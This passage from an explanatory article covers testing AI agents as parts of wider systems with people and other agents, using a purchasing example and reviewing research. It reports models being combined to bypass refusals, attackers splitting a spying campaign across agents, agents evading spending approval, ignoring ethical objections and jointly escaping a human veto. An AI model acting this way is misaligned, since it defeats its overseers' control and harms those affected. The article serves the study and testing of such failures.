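# Testing AI together with the people and other AI systems it interacts with

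## What is the unit under test, and where can its boundary be drawn?

Testing an AI system means giving it inputs under known conditions and judging its response. Developers mostly test one system at a time. For example, a language model (the kind of software behind chatbots, which writes text by predicting what comes next) answers a fixed set of questions, and someone counts the right answers. In use, the same model works with people who rely on it, override it or misread it, and often with other AI systems that pass it their output. Testing AI together with those people and systems is meant to find the failures that appear only when they interact, before users run into them. The methods come from software engineering, military testing and the study of how people work with machines.

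The unit under test is everything inside the boundary of a test, and the test observes how those parts behave together. The test's designer has to decide first what to include. Defence testers call the unit the "test article", which *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) defines broadly enough to include a single component, a whole system or several systems working together. Software engineers prefer "system under test". The word "unit" can mislead here, because programmers use it for something small. In *Larger Testing*, a chapter of Google's book on software engineering, Graves uses "the unit under test" to mean a piece of code that one engineer has written, typically one class or module. In the wider sense, a unit can be as large as an office full of people and the software they use.

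A component test runs one part without the others and produces component evidence. An integration test joins two or more parts and checks what passes between them. A system test, or end-to-end test, runs the whole assembly with as many of the real surrounding services as the testers can manage. In the smaller tests, stand-ins called test doubles replace the missing parts. Graves compares the small test to a physics problem set in a vacuum, saying it is fast and reliable but misses some kinds of defect.

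Testers usually work up through these levels in order. This is called staged testing, and it saves work because each level relies on the results from the level below and checks only what the new level adds. If a payment program has already been shown to round correctly, nobody needs to test the rounding again once the program is part of a shop's website. Integration tests are still needed because parts can behave differently once assembled. Richard and colleagues give two conditions for staged testing to save work. First, a part's behaviour in its own test must remain a reliable guide to its behaviour in the assembly, so that testers can limit and explain any difference. Second, testers must be able to work out what the whole will do from the parts and their specified connections. AI agents make both conditions harder to meet, because one agent's input is text that another agent has composed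 on the spot.

### One purchasing assistant at three levels

Richard and colleagues divide the testing problem into three nested levels: the model, the agent, and the deployed system with its operators and organisation. Their examples are military, but the same levels apply in an office.

Suppose a company uses AI agents for its purchasing. An employee asks for 40 laptops on a budget of €50,000, tax included. A planning agent breaks the request into steps, a supplier-search agent looks for offers, and a payment agent places the order and pays the invoice. A person in the finance department has to approve the order before the agent pays.

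The lowest level is the language model, which we can assume all three agents share. A tester can give it several hundred supplier quotations, ask for the unit price and delivery date in each, and score the answers. Developers cannot yet determine a model's reasoning from its internal mechanism, so they test at this level by observing its responses to selected inputs. Some capabilities and faults will therefore stay hidden until the model is in use.

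An agent is the model together with the memory, tools and control loop that let it act over many steps. If the unit under test is the supplier-search agent, the tester gives it a web browser and its notes from earlier orders, and can see which sites it queried, in what order, and whether it stopped too early. A good final answer is no longer enough to pass, since the agent may have reached it in a way the company would not accept. An agent that keeps notes also changes as its notes accumulate, so next month it will be a different unit under test even if nobody has changed its code.

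The deployed system consists of all three agents, the approver, and the company around them, including its spending rules, its deadlines and whoever covers for the approver during holidays. Introducing agents into an organisation changes who decides what, who talks to whom and who knows what. Richard and colleagues point out that this can alter how well people and machines perform together even when the technology stays the same. Before the agents were introduced, a purchasing clerk rang the supplier and noticed during the call that the quotation left out tax. Checking the tax is missing from the agents' instructions because it was never written into the clerk's job.

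The supplier-search agent is instructed to return list prices, and it correctly returns €1,100 per laptop, or €44,000 in total, before tax. The planning agent compares €44,000 with the €50,000 budget and passes the order on. The approver sees "€44,000, within budget" and approves it. The supplier then adds 20% tax and sends an invoice for €52,800. The payment agent confirms that the items and order number match the approved order, and pays. The supplier-search and payment agents would each pass their own component tests, and so would the planning agent if its tester had always supplied prices with tax included.

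The closest parallel in Richard and colleagues is a planning system with separate agents for supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each agent produces a sound plan, but the plans assume different positions and timings for the same forces, and the contradiction arises only when someone combines them. That case is a constructed illustration too. The paper draws on 240 documented test practices and about a dozen expert interviews. The researchers acknowledge that their account of where those practices fall short is mostly inferred from how agents work, and that they ran no tests of their own. The paper is a good guide to where problems might occur, but weak evidence of how often they do.

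### Three ways to widen the boundary

A tester can start with one agent and add the user, other agents, or the environment they all share. The tester can add any of these without the others, so a test can have a person approve a single agent's actions, or run several agents together with no person present.

Adding the user makes the unit under test a human-AI team, which is one or more people and AI systems working on a shared task and measured by their joint result. Testers can then observe whether the approver catches a bad order, how long that takes, and whether attention fades after two hundred good ones. Approval counts alone can't show whether the approver is still checking carefully. In a scenario about reallocating military units, Richard and colleagues note that approval rates rise both when the system becomes more reliable and when approving becomes routine, so they want testers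 to record the rejections and the reasons for them.

A joint result also needs a baseline. The National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023), a chapter from a report on testing AI for the US Air Force, offers three: the human alone, the AI alone, and the previous version of the two together. For the purchasing assistant, these would be the clerk buying without agents, the agents buying without an approver, and last year's set-up. If the team gets 95 orders in 100 right and the clerk alone gets 97, adding the agents has reduced accuracy. According to the chapter, measures for such comparisons are hard to formulate, and early versions of an AI model often do worse than the system they are meant to replace.

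Adding other agents gives a multi-agent system, in which two or more agents exchange messages or act on the same environment. A tester can then examine the handoffs, the points at which one agent or person passes work or information to another. The tax error occurs at a handoff. So does a subtler failure, in which the search agent's guess about a delivery date reaches the approver, two agents later, as a fact. With all three agents inside the boundary, a tester can trace the date from one agent to the next and see where it stopped being presented as a guess.

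The shared environment is whatever the agents read from and act on, such as the supplier's stock, the company's budget ledger and the payment network. Agents can affect one another through it without exchanging messages. Suppose two departments each have a purchasing assistant, and the ledger shows €60,000 left. Both assistants read that figure at the same moment, and each commits €50,000. A test that gives each assistant its own copy of the ledger will never produce this overspend.

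Whatever stays outside the boundary, if the task needs it at all, requires a stand-in: a fake bank, a canned supplier website, a language model playing the approver. Graves describes the resulting choice as a conflict between fidelity, how closely the tested system matches the real one, and hermeticity, how well the test keeps out everything else. His arithmetic on stand-ins is worth repeating. If two of them each reproduce the real service with only 10% accuracy, the chance of a bug when the real parts come together is 1 − (0.1 × 0.1), or 99%. He chose the 10% to make the point. With three stand-ins that are each 95% faithful, the same sum gives about 14%, which is still a lot for software that pays invoices. (The sum treats the stand-ins' errors as independent and counts every mismatch as a bug, so it is a rough guide at best.)

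Wider tests also run slowly, fail for reasons unrelated to the thing being tested, and tend to lack an owner. Graves's question about who diagnoses the failure when a test spans several teams would arise at our imaginary company, where each agent's builders could truthfully show that it had followed its instructions.

### Interaction effects and emergent behaviour

A wider boundary may reveal an interaction effect, which is the part of an outcome that appears only when two or more factors are present together, beyond the sum of their separate effects. For example, prices without tax do little harm if the approver's screen shows the full quotation, because a finance officer will see the words "excluding tax". Showing only a one-line summary also does little harm if the prices include tax. But when the prices exclude tax and the screen shows only the summary, over-budget orders go through.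 A tester can measure an interaction effect by switching each factor on and off.

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of an assembled system that cannot be traced to any one of its parts. It can still have a traceable cause. With complete logs, an engineer could trace the €52,800 payment quite precisely to a mismatch between two sets of instructions, but not to a faulty agent, because no agent was faulty.

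*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) defines the harmful kind, which it calls an emergent systemic risk, as a collective property that meets three conditions: evaluations of a single model cannot observe it, it arises from the structure and dynamics of interaction, and it reduces system-level safety, reliability or accountability. The overspend on laptops meets all three. The second condition is needed to exclude problems such as an ordinary fault in one agent's memory, which a test of the bare model would also miss. Bisconti and colleagues call their taxonomy conceptual and preliminary and leave experiments for later, so it gives testers a vocabulary but no estimate of how common these risks are.

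The third part of the definition restricts it to harm, but emergent behaviour can also be useful. For example, the payment agent's record of late deliveries might steer the search agent away from unreliable suppliers, which the company would welcome, even though nobody wrote a rule for it. Richard and colleagues observe that flexible joint problem-solving is a main reason for building multi-agent systems. A tester therefore has to show that useful emergent behaviour is dependable, as well as that harmful emergent behaviour is rare.

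### Where the idea comes from

No single paper introduced the idea of testing AI along with its surroundings. In software, wide tests are at least as old as the current habit of writing small ones. Graves recounts that Google's advertising team had an automated end-to-end test in 2001, two years before the company's web server team required automated tests, and that the emphasis on small tests came afterwards.

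The US military separates developmental testing from operational testing. Developmental testing covers components, subsystems and their integration. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes operational testing as centred on tactics and operating concepts. The people operating the equipment became an established concern after the Vietnam War, when the Air Force linked limits on performance to poor cockpit design and began to design aircraft around their crews.

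*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), which came out of a series of workshops in 2019 and 2020, was early in arguing that assurance of autonomous systems has to be understood "in the context of a team with humans and other autonomous agents". It doesn't use the phrase "unit under test", but the idea is the same. It also criticized the lack of testbeds for measuring such teams in settings as complex as the real ones. Three years later, the National Academies found that the Air Force still had no standard, repeatable process for measuring how well people and systems work together.

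Official guidance then came quickly. In May 2024 the US Department of Defense's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2024) announced separate testing frameworks for models, human-systems integration, systems integration and operational use. The purchasing error would fall partly under human-systems integration and partly under systems integration. That September the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (2024) concluded that a harness for AI, the apparatus that feeds a system its inputs and records what it does, must allow for human users and for other AI systems that may themselves change over time. It also concluded that building one needed more research. From December, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) set procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The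 department's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for developmental testers, lists emergent behaviour among the areas where testing is critical, along with human-machine teaming and calibrated trust (reliance that matches what the system can do). A companion volume, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), followed in September 2025.

Methods have lagged behind the guidance. Richard and colleagues reviewed public documents, most of them from the US, the UK and NATO, and concluded in August 2026 that the record supports narrow claims about what an agentic system will do, where the methods are mature enough, but not broad claims about the behaviour of the whole. Classified programmes may have got further.

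## Why do tests of the parts fail to predict the whole?

Staged testing depends on each part behaving in the assembly as it did in its own test, and on the tester knowing what each part passes on and how the next one reacts. Ordinary software usually meets both conditions closely enough. Suppose the company's old order form sent its payment program a supplier number, an amount, and a checkbox value for whether the amount included tax. The engineers settled that format before they wrote either program. A tester could feed the payment program every kind of valid record, plus some invalid ones, and be fairly sure of having covered whatever the form could send.

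Agents' messages to one another follow no such format, and according to Richard and colleagues, this is why agents weaken both conditions. The search agent may write "€1,100 each, 40 in stock" on Monday and "about €1,100, tax to be confirmed" on Tuesday, and no document lists everything it might write.

The first condition is hard to meet because the planning agent's test results describe how it handles the tester's messages, which may be quite unlike the search agent's. Shared memory also makes it harder to meet. If all three agents keep their notes in one file, one wrong entry can change how all of them behave, while a tester watching any one of them sees only a small shift. The second condition is also a problem, because nobody has specified the couplings. The planning agent may query the search agent once or five times, and it may or may not forward the approver's comments to the payment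 agent.

A company can partly restore the old arrangement by making its agents fill in fixed fields, including one for tax. That would probably have prevented the €52,800 invoice. But an automatic check on the fields catches only malformed entries, so a record still passes if the search agent ticks the wrong tax box. The fields also cover only the problems that somebody anticipated.

### Four pathways from sound parts to a faulty whole

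Richard and colleagues describe four pathways that complicate testing once agents work together: emergence within the system, joint inconsistency, propagation and configuration. The purchasing assistant can illustrate each.

As an example of emergence, suppose the payment agent has to send any order above €25,000 to a second approver, which takes two days. The planning agent has to finish requests quickly, and it keeps notes on how long each one took. After a month, it learns from its notes that small orders finish sooner and starts splitting large orders into smaller ones. The company has lost its spending control, even though the payment agent applies the threshold correctly and nobody told the planning agent to avoid it. The planning agent would have had no reason to split orders in a component test, because there would have been no second approver to wait for.

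Joint inconsistency occurs when outputs that are each valid contradict one another when combined. For example, an employee asks for laptops and docking stations, and the planning agent sends the search agent two separate requests. The search agent finds a good price for each, but the docking stations don't fit the laptops. A tester who examined either purchase alone would find nothing wrong.

In propagation, an error spreads from one agent to the next and looks better founded with each retelling, as when the guessed delivery date reaches the approver as a fact. According to Richard and colleagues, whether the error grows or fades depends more on the layout of the system than on the error. If the guess travels through the planning agent alone, one query might stop it. If the planning and payment agents both receive and report it, the approver sees what look like two independent confirmations.

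Configuration is how the parts connect. If the company lets the payment agent see the budget as well as the approved order, the same three agents have the information they need to notice that €52,800 is more than €50,000. Richard and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which the choice of framework, the software that links the agents, affected performance about as much as the choice of model. Testing the model alone doesn't measure the framework's effect.

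### Two models and an attacker

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Their report is guidance for organisations, so the evidence for this warning must come from other sources.

An early experiment, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024), simulated an attacker who wants working code with a deliberate security flaw. Strong commercial models of the time, such as Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, could write the code but refused to include the flaw. Weaker open models, which anyone could download and run, would usually try but often couldn't write a working program. The attacker therefore asked the strong model for secure code and had the weak model add the flaw. The strong model didn't refuse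 because the request it received was harmless.

On 300 tasks, Claude 3 Opus alone never succeeded, Llama 2 70B (an open model from Meta) succeeded 2% of the time from a single prompt, and the two together succeeded 43% of the time. When Llama did both steps itself, its rate was still only about 3%. Most of the gain therefore came from combining the models rather than from splitting the job. The results for all five weaker models show how far the separate tests could have guided a developer:

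| Weaker model | Success alone, single prompt | Success with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 10% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 31% |

The often-quoted 43% comes from the most dramatic contrast in the table. Every model did better with Opus than alone, but their ranking changed. Mixtral looks about twelve times as dangerous as Llama 2 70B when the two are tested alone, but it is less dangerous than Llama when each is paired with Opus.

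Jones and colleagues found that the weaker models failed mainly for lack of skill, so it would be misleading to say that both models "complied" less than 3% of the time. A low score of this kind gives little reassurance, because a stronger partner can supply the missing skill. The experiment is also limited because its models are long out of date, Claude wrote the programming questions, and GPT-4, not a security expert, judged the answers.

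The attack also needs a person who sets out to combine the models, which has since happened outside the laboratory. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a hacking group used Claude to split a spying campaign into harmless-looking pieces and gave the pieces to other Claude agents.

### The same model, alone and in an organisation

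Most companies deploy agents for ordinary work rather than attacks, so they need to know what happens when well-behaved agents cooperate. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing one model working alone with an "AI organization" in which copies of the same model took different roles. Erik Jones, who also worked on the 2024 study, is a co-author. Five of the eight researchers work at Anthropic, and the main results concern Anthropic's own models.

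The study used 12 tasks in which the profitable answer differed from the ethical one. Ten of the tasks asked for a consulting proposal, and each drew on a real enforcement action by a US federal agency. One asked how a regional bank could raise its profits, which a real lender had done through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks asked for software. One program had to recommend news articles from a collection in which the fake stories attracted more views, and the other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

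The consultancy agents worked as managers, specialists and interns and sent each other emails. The software agents divided the work through tickets and approved each other's code. In the consultancy tasks, the single agent also received the list of roles and an instruction to simulate a discussion among them, which made role-play alone less likely to explain any difference.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better on average than single agents at the business goal and worse on ethics. A language model graded the consulting proposals from 1 to 7 against principles adapted from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude, and the organisations scored 2.92 points lower. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often and a refusal counted as perfectly ethical, but without refusals the gap was still 2.27 points. Crowdworkers, whose scores represent lay judgement,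 then rated 74 of the proposals without knowing where they came from. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the organisations 0.38 and the single agents 0.72. The language model's scores showed a larger gap in the same direction, 0.42 against 0.85.

The transcripts suggest how this happened. A manager agent split the job into sub-tasks, and whatever it didn't write into a sub-task tended to disappear, much as the tax check did when agents replaced the purchasing clerk. Agents with a broad role raised ethical concerns, while agents with a narrow one, such as financial projections, mostly did not. Other agents ignored emails from those that objected, then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, a coding agent approved a colleague's strategy for maximising misinformation even though it had written a more balanced algorithm.

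However, a group of agents doesn't always behave worse than its members. When Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap on the 0-to-1 scale shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored about equally low on ethics in both arrangements. Organisations built from GPT-5-mini were bad at the work, partly because the agents couldn't send emails in the right format. A tester who had only the single-agent results could not have predicted which of the three gaps would shrink with the new model.

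One finding from Shen and colleagues fits poorly with the configuration pathway. They sampled 90 consultancy organisations that varied in size, roles and connections, and these variations made little difference to the gap. The studies that found a large effect of connections between agents measured how well the agents performed their tasks. Connections may therefore matter more for competence than for ethics, though neither set of results settles this.

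### Agents that defer alone and act together

The transcripts in Shen and colleagues contain many dropped instructions and ignored warnings, but a mathematical model suggests that a group can go wrong without any such lapse. The model comes from *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026), which studies corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people oversee it, correct it and switch it off.

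They start from a model with one agent, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. The agent can act, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. It doesn't know how much its action is worth to the person. Waiting has the advantage that the person can veto a harmful action, but the person sometimes chooses wrongly. Let μ be the value the agent expects from acting, σ its uncertainty about that value (the standard deviation of a normal distribution), and β the person's tendency to choose erratically. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the agent is corrigible, meaning that waiting is at least as good for it as either alternative, exactly when

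|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

An uncertain agent therefore defers and a confident one doesn't, and an erratic overseer makes deferring less attractive.

In their example, two agents under one marketing manager each control an advertising campaign for the same firm. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. When σ and β are both 1, the limit is 0.5, so each agent would wait if the other were switched off. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget 40/60 between them, and the joint value is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are what the campaigns would be worth if each ran alone.

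Suppose agent 2 launches without asking. If agent 1 waits, the manager might run only agent 2's campaign, which agent 1 considers harmful, so agent 1's expected payoff is −0.18. Agent 1 launches too, because that raises its expected payoff to −0.10. When agent 1 launches, agent 2 also does better by launching, with an expected payoff of 0.10 compared with 0.03 for waiting. Both agents launching is the only pure Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of definite choices where neither agent can gain by changing only its own choice. The manager has lost the veto over both campaigns, although each agent would have passed a corrigibility test on its own.

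In general, what an agent's action adds, given what the other agent is doing, must satisfy the limit above. If agent 2 acts, agent 1's contribution is the joint value minus u₂. In the example, this equals 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂, which has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The limit is then 0.16, and the mean is well above it. If the joint value were u₁ + u₂, agent 1's contribution would be u₁, the same as when it was alone. Agrawal and colleagues prove that in this additive case, corrigibility carries over from the parts to the whole for any number of agents.

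Testers can look for places where one part's actions change the value of another's. Two departments that buy from separate budgets are close to the additive case, but two that share a ledger are not, because each purchase changes what the other is worth.

Agrawal and colleagues show that this failure is possible, but they tested no actual AI system. The agents in their example are barely corrigible to begin with, since waiting alone earns them 0.49 and acting alone earns 0.48. The researchers say they found the same failure with many other ways of combining payoffs, but they leave those plots to a longer version of the paper. Their agents decide simultaneously and cannot communicate, and communication could make the problem better or worse.

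### The case against widening the boundary

A sceptic could use some of the same evidence to defend component tests. In the 2024 experiment, a developer who knew that one model could write good code and another would accept harmful requests would have had good reason to worry about the pair. Most of the gap disappeared in two of the three settings with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. The whole is also sometimes close to the sum of its parts. Anderson cites results from Anthropic suggesting that coordinated groups of agents find about as many software vulnerabilities as agents working separately, after adjusting for the amount of text they process.

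Tests of the parts are therefore still informative about the whole. They can rule out a bad part with little effort, and they often correctly predict the direction of an effect. They are less reliable for predicting its size or for ranking one combination against another.

Even a single agent's safety score may depend heavily on the test. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on four standard safety tests and found no evidence that the tests ranked the models alike. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Some disagreement is natural because the tests covered different kinds of risk, but calling a model "safe on its own" means little without specifying the test.

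A cleverer test of one agent would often expose the same fault. A single message quoting a price without tax could reveal the planning agent's mistake, and a tester could give one model the narrow financial task from Shen and colleagues' consultancy and see whether it mentions the ethics. But it is hard to know which message to send without first running the assembled system. Once a run has revealed the message, testers can replay it to the single agent with little effort whenever they change something. Anderson accepts that single-agent tests might in theory bring out the same behaviour, but argues that they can't show how a larger group would develop or what it could do together.

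Developers have done little of this wider testing, at least in public. In August 2026, Anderson looked at system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models. Apart from some basic tests of multi-agent capability in the card for Claude Opus 5, he found only one multi-agent evaluation in use: Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing businesses.

The objection that testing the whole system is too expensive is harder to answer. Richard and colleagues note that the number of tests needed to cover a system grows exponentially with the number of agents, and that the effect a tester is looking for may be smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. They also endorse a rule from Reid and colleagues that the safety of the whole team must be reassessed after a change to the team, so a company that replaces its search agent has to test the whole team again. Even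 with pairs of models, Jones and colleagues had about 12,000 outputs to judge, and they used GPT-4 because experts would have been too expensive. Reid and colleagues recommend expanding tests in stages, starting with simulations and exposing the system to real consequences only gradually. This limits the damage from a failed test, but the later stages are still expensive.

A wider test also makes a failure harder to attribute. When three agents and an approver produce a bad order, the fault could lie with any of the four or with any handoff between them. Shen and colleagues kept the model and the task the same and changed only whether the model worked alone, which shows that the organisation made the difference but not which feature of it did. Complete logs of the handoffs can narrow down the cause further, and so can planting a known error and following it through the system. Testers still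 need the component results, which help rule out possible causes. If the purchasing company skipped the wider test, it would still have to find out what caused the €52,800 invoice, but only after the money had gone.

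## What do tests find when people are part of the system?

In most of the experiments described so far, models exchanged messages only with other models, and people at most graded the results. Including people requires a different method, because testers can't reset a person between runs and two people differ far more than two copies of a model. Researchers have therefore borrowed from medicine and psychology. They recruit participants, assign them at random to work with or without the AI, and compare the results.

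### Three comparisons on the same tasks

The full design measures the team, the person alone and the AI alone on the same tasks. Comparing the team with the person alone shows whether access to the AI helps, and comparing it with the AI alone shows whether the person adds anything. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) uses "augmentation" for a team that beats the unaided person and "synergy" for a team that beats both the person and the AI. Comparing the person alone with the AI alone shows which to choose if only one can be used, but it doesn't predict how well they would do together.

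Suppose the purchasing clerk gets 90 of 100 orders right, the agents alone get 96, and the agents with an approver get 93. The company selling the agents could truthfully say that they do better than the clerk, and an accountant looking for savings could truthfully say that the approver makes the results worse. The company using the agents might still keep the approver because somebody has to answer for the spending, but it couldn't justify that decision by accuracy.

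Without random assignment, the keenest or most skilled employees might be the ones who choose to use the agents, and their skill would be mistaken for an effect of the AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that, even in a randomised trial, people in the comparison group may use AI without permission or pick up its effects from colleagues who have it. If the effects spread between colleagues, researchers may need to randomise whole teams instead of individuals. They also have to decide which tools the comparison group may use. Most people without a chatbot would have a search engine, so a comparison with people who have neither would overstate the chatbot's benefit.

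### Medical advice for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) made all three comparisons in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (LLM stands for large language model). Three doctors wrote ten short scenarios about health problems that people might have at home. They revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

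The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Each read up to two scenarios, chose a course of action, and named the medical conditions that informed the choice. Three groups each chatted with a different language model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

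When the researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group, who did what they would normally do at home, chose the right action about as often as the people using a model. They were significantly better at naming a relevant condition, with 1.76 times the odds.

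The transcripts show where the models' knowledge went missing:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the scenario | Named one while chatting with a user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Users caused some of the loss by leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 of the opening messages gave only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16 conversations, the user mentioned more symptoms later. But roughly half of the loss, or more, came after a model had already mentioned a relevant condition, since so few of the users' final answers included one. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which only 34.0% were right. Users then listed 1.33 on average, of which 38.7% were right, so they were hardly better than chance at picking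 the correct ones.

The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. A model told one of them to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to seek emergency care. Some users noticed a model's mistakes and steered the conversation away from them.

The 94.9% figure comes from giving the models a complete case description written by doctors. Patients at home have no such text, so the figure measures medical knowledge rather than a service anyone could offer. The gap might be wider for real patients, who have to notice their symptoms before they can report them, or narrower, since someone in pain may try harder than a volunteer paid £2.25.

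Neither of the cheaper tests that Bean and colleagues tried would have predicted the result. On 236 questions in the style of medical licensing exams, chosen to match the scenarios, models sometimes scored above 80% on topics where their users scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with simulated users, played by GPT-4o. In 300 conversations, these simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, which is much better than the real people did. They were also too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. Their success at naming conditions had no relationship to which scenarios real people found difficult. (Whether better simulations could replace real users is a separate question.)

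The trial ran from August to October 2024, so it tested older models. Newer ones have more medical knowledge and may be better at prompting users for missing symptoms. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether such gains would reach users or just widen the gap between how models perform alone and how people perform with them.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

The other large trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI helps untrained people do laboratory work that could be misused. Companies and governments worried that it would, because models already outperformed experts on some written biology tests. The trial had no AI-alone arm because a language model can't handle laboratory equipment.

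The trial gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks to attempt five tasks without being taught how. Together, the tasks model the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group of 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked. The other 77 had internet access and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

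The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it doesn't prove that the models gave no help.

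The secondary results suggest that AI gave some help. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without AI, a difference that just missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers chose a statistical model that pooled the tasks. It estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI as without it, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. At most, these results support the conclusion that models from mid-2025 probably gave a modest benefit.

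Between weeks 2 and 8, participants with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

Not all researchers agree that such studies should test for an effect. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes, after a trial run of its own protocol, that researchers should describe how AI changes people's behaviour rather than aim for statistical power. The step-by-step record from Hong and colleagues was indeed more informative than their main outcome. But more than half of the people without AI in their study also succeeded at growing cells. Without that control group, an observer might have credited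 AI with most of the success.

### The average over many experiments

Each trial covers one kind of task, a few models and one group of people. A meta-analysis combines many trials to estimate an average effect. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known meta-analysis of human-AI teams, covered 106 experiments from 74 papers, mostly with older kinds of AI. It measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Teams beat people working alone by 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average team ahead of about 74% of unaided people. But teams did worse, by 0.23, than the better of the person and the AI working alone.

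Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), combining 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in their earlier review. Human-AI teams beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the person or AI alone by 0.35. The second figure's 95% confidence interval, 0.18 to 0.52, includes the earlier 0.23, so it doesn't show that teamwork has become worse. The results suggest that the earlier pattern also holds for generative AI.

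Only 171 of the 1,955 results came with a test of the AI alone, although that is usually the cheapest condition to run, so most of the literature can't show whether the person added anything. Comparing a team with the better of the person or the AI working alone is also slightly unfair to the team. When the two are about equally good, taking the higher of two noisy scores tends to exaggerate what the better one can do.

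AI agents carried out the 2026 review, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each step, which they describe as a sanity check, not a formal study of reliability. They also found that over 90% of the variation between results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average may not apply to a purchasing company's own approver.

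Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the experiments understate how well teams can perform. They reexamined the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that a typical participant attended one session, had no practice, did about 30 trials, and never learned which answers were right. Only 10 studies included conditions with that feedback. Teams tended to beat the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.30, when participants received both feedback and explanations of the AI's advice, but fell short by 0.31 when they received explanations without feedback.

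The positive figure is uncertain. It comes from just 24 results and has a range of −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so some other difference between the studies may explain the result. The idea is still useful for designing tests, whether they give more feedback than the job does or less. An approver who never hears about overpaid invoices has no way to learn which orders to doubt. If approvers learn after each order in a test whether their decision was right, but never learn this at work, the test will probably overstate how well they perform on the job.

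### Teams that beat both

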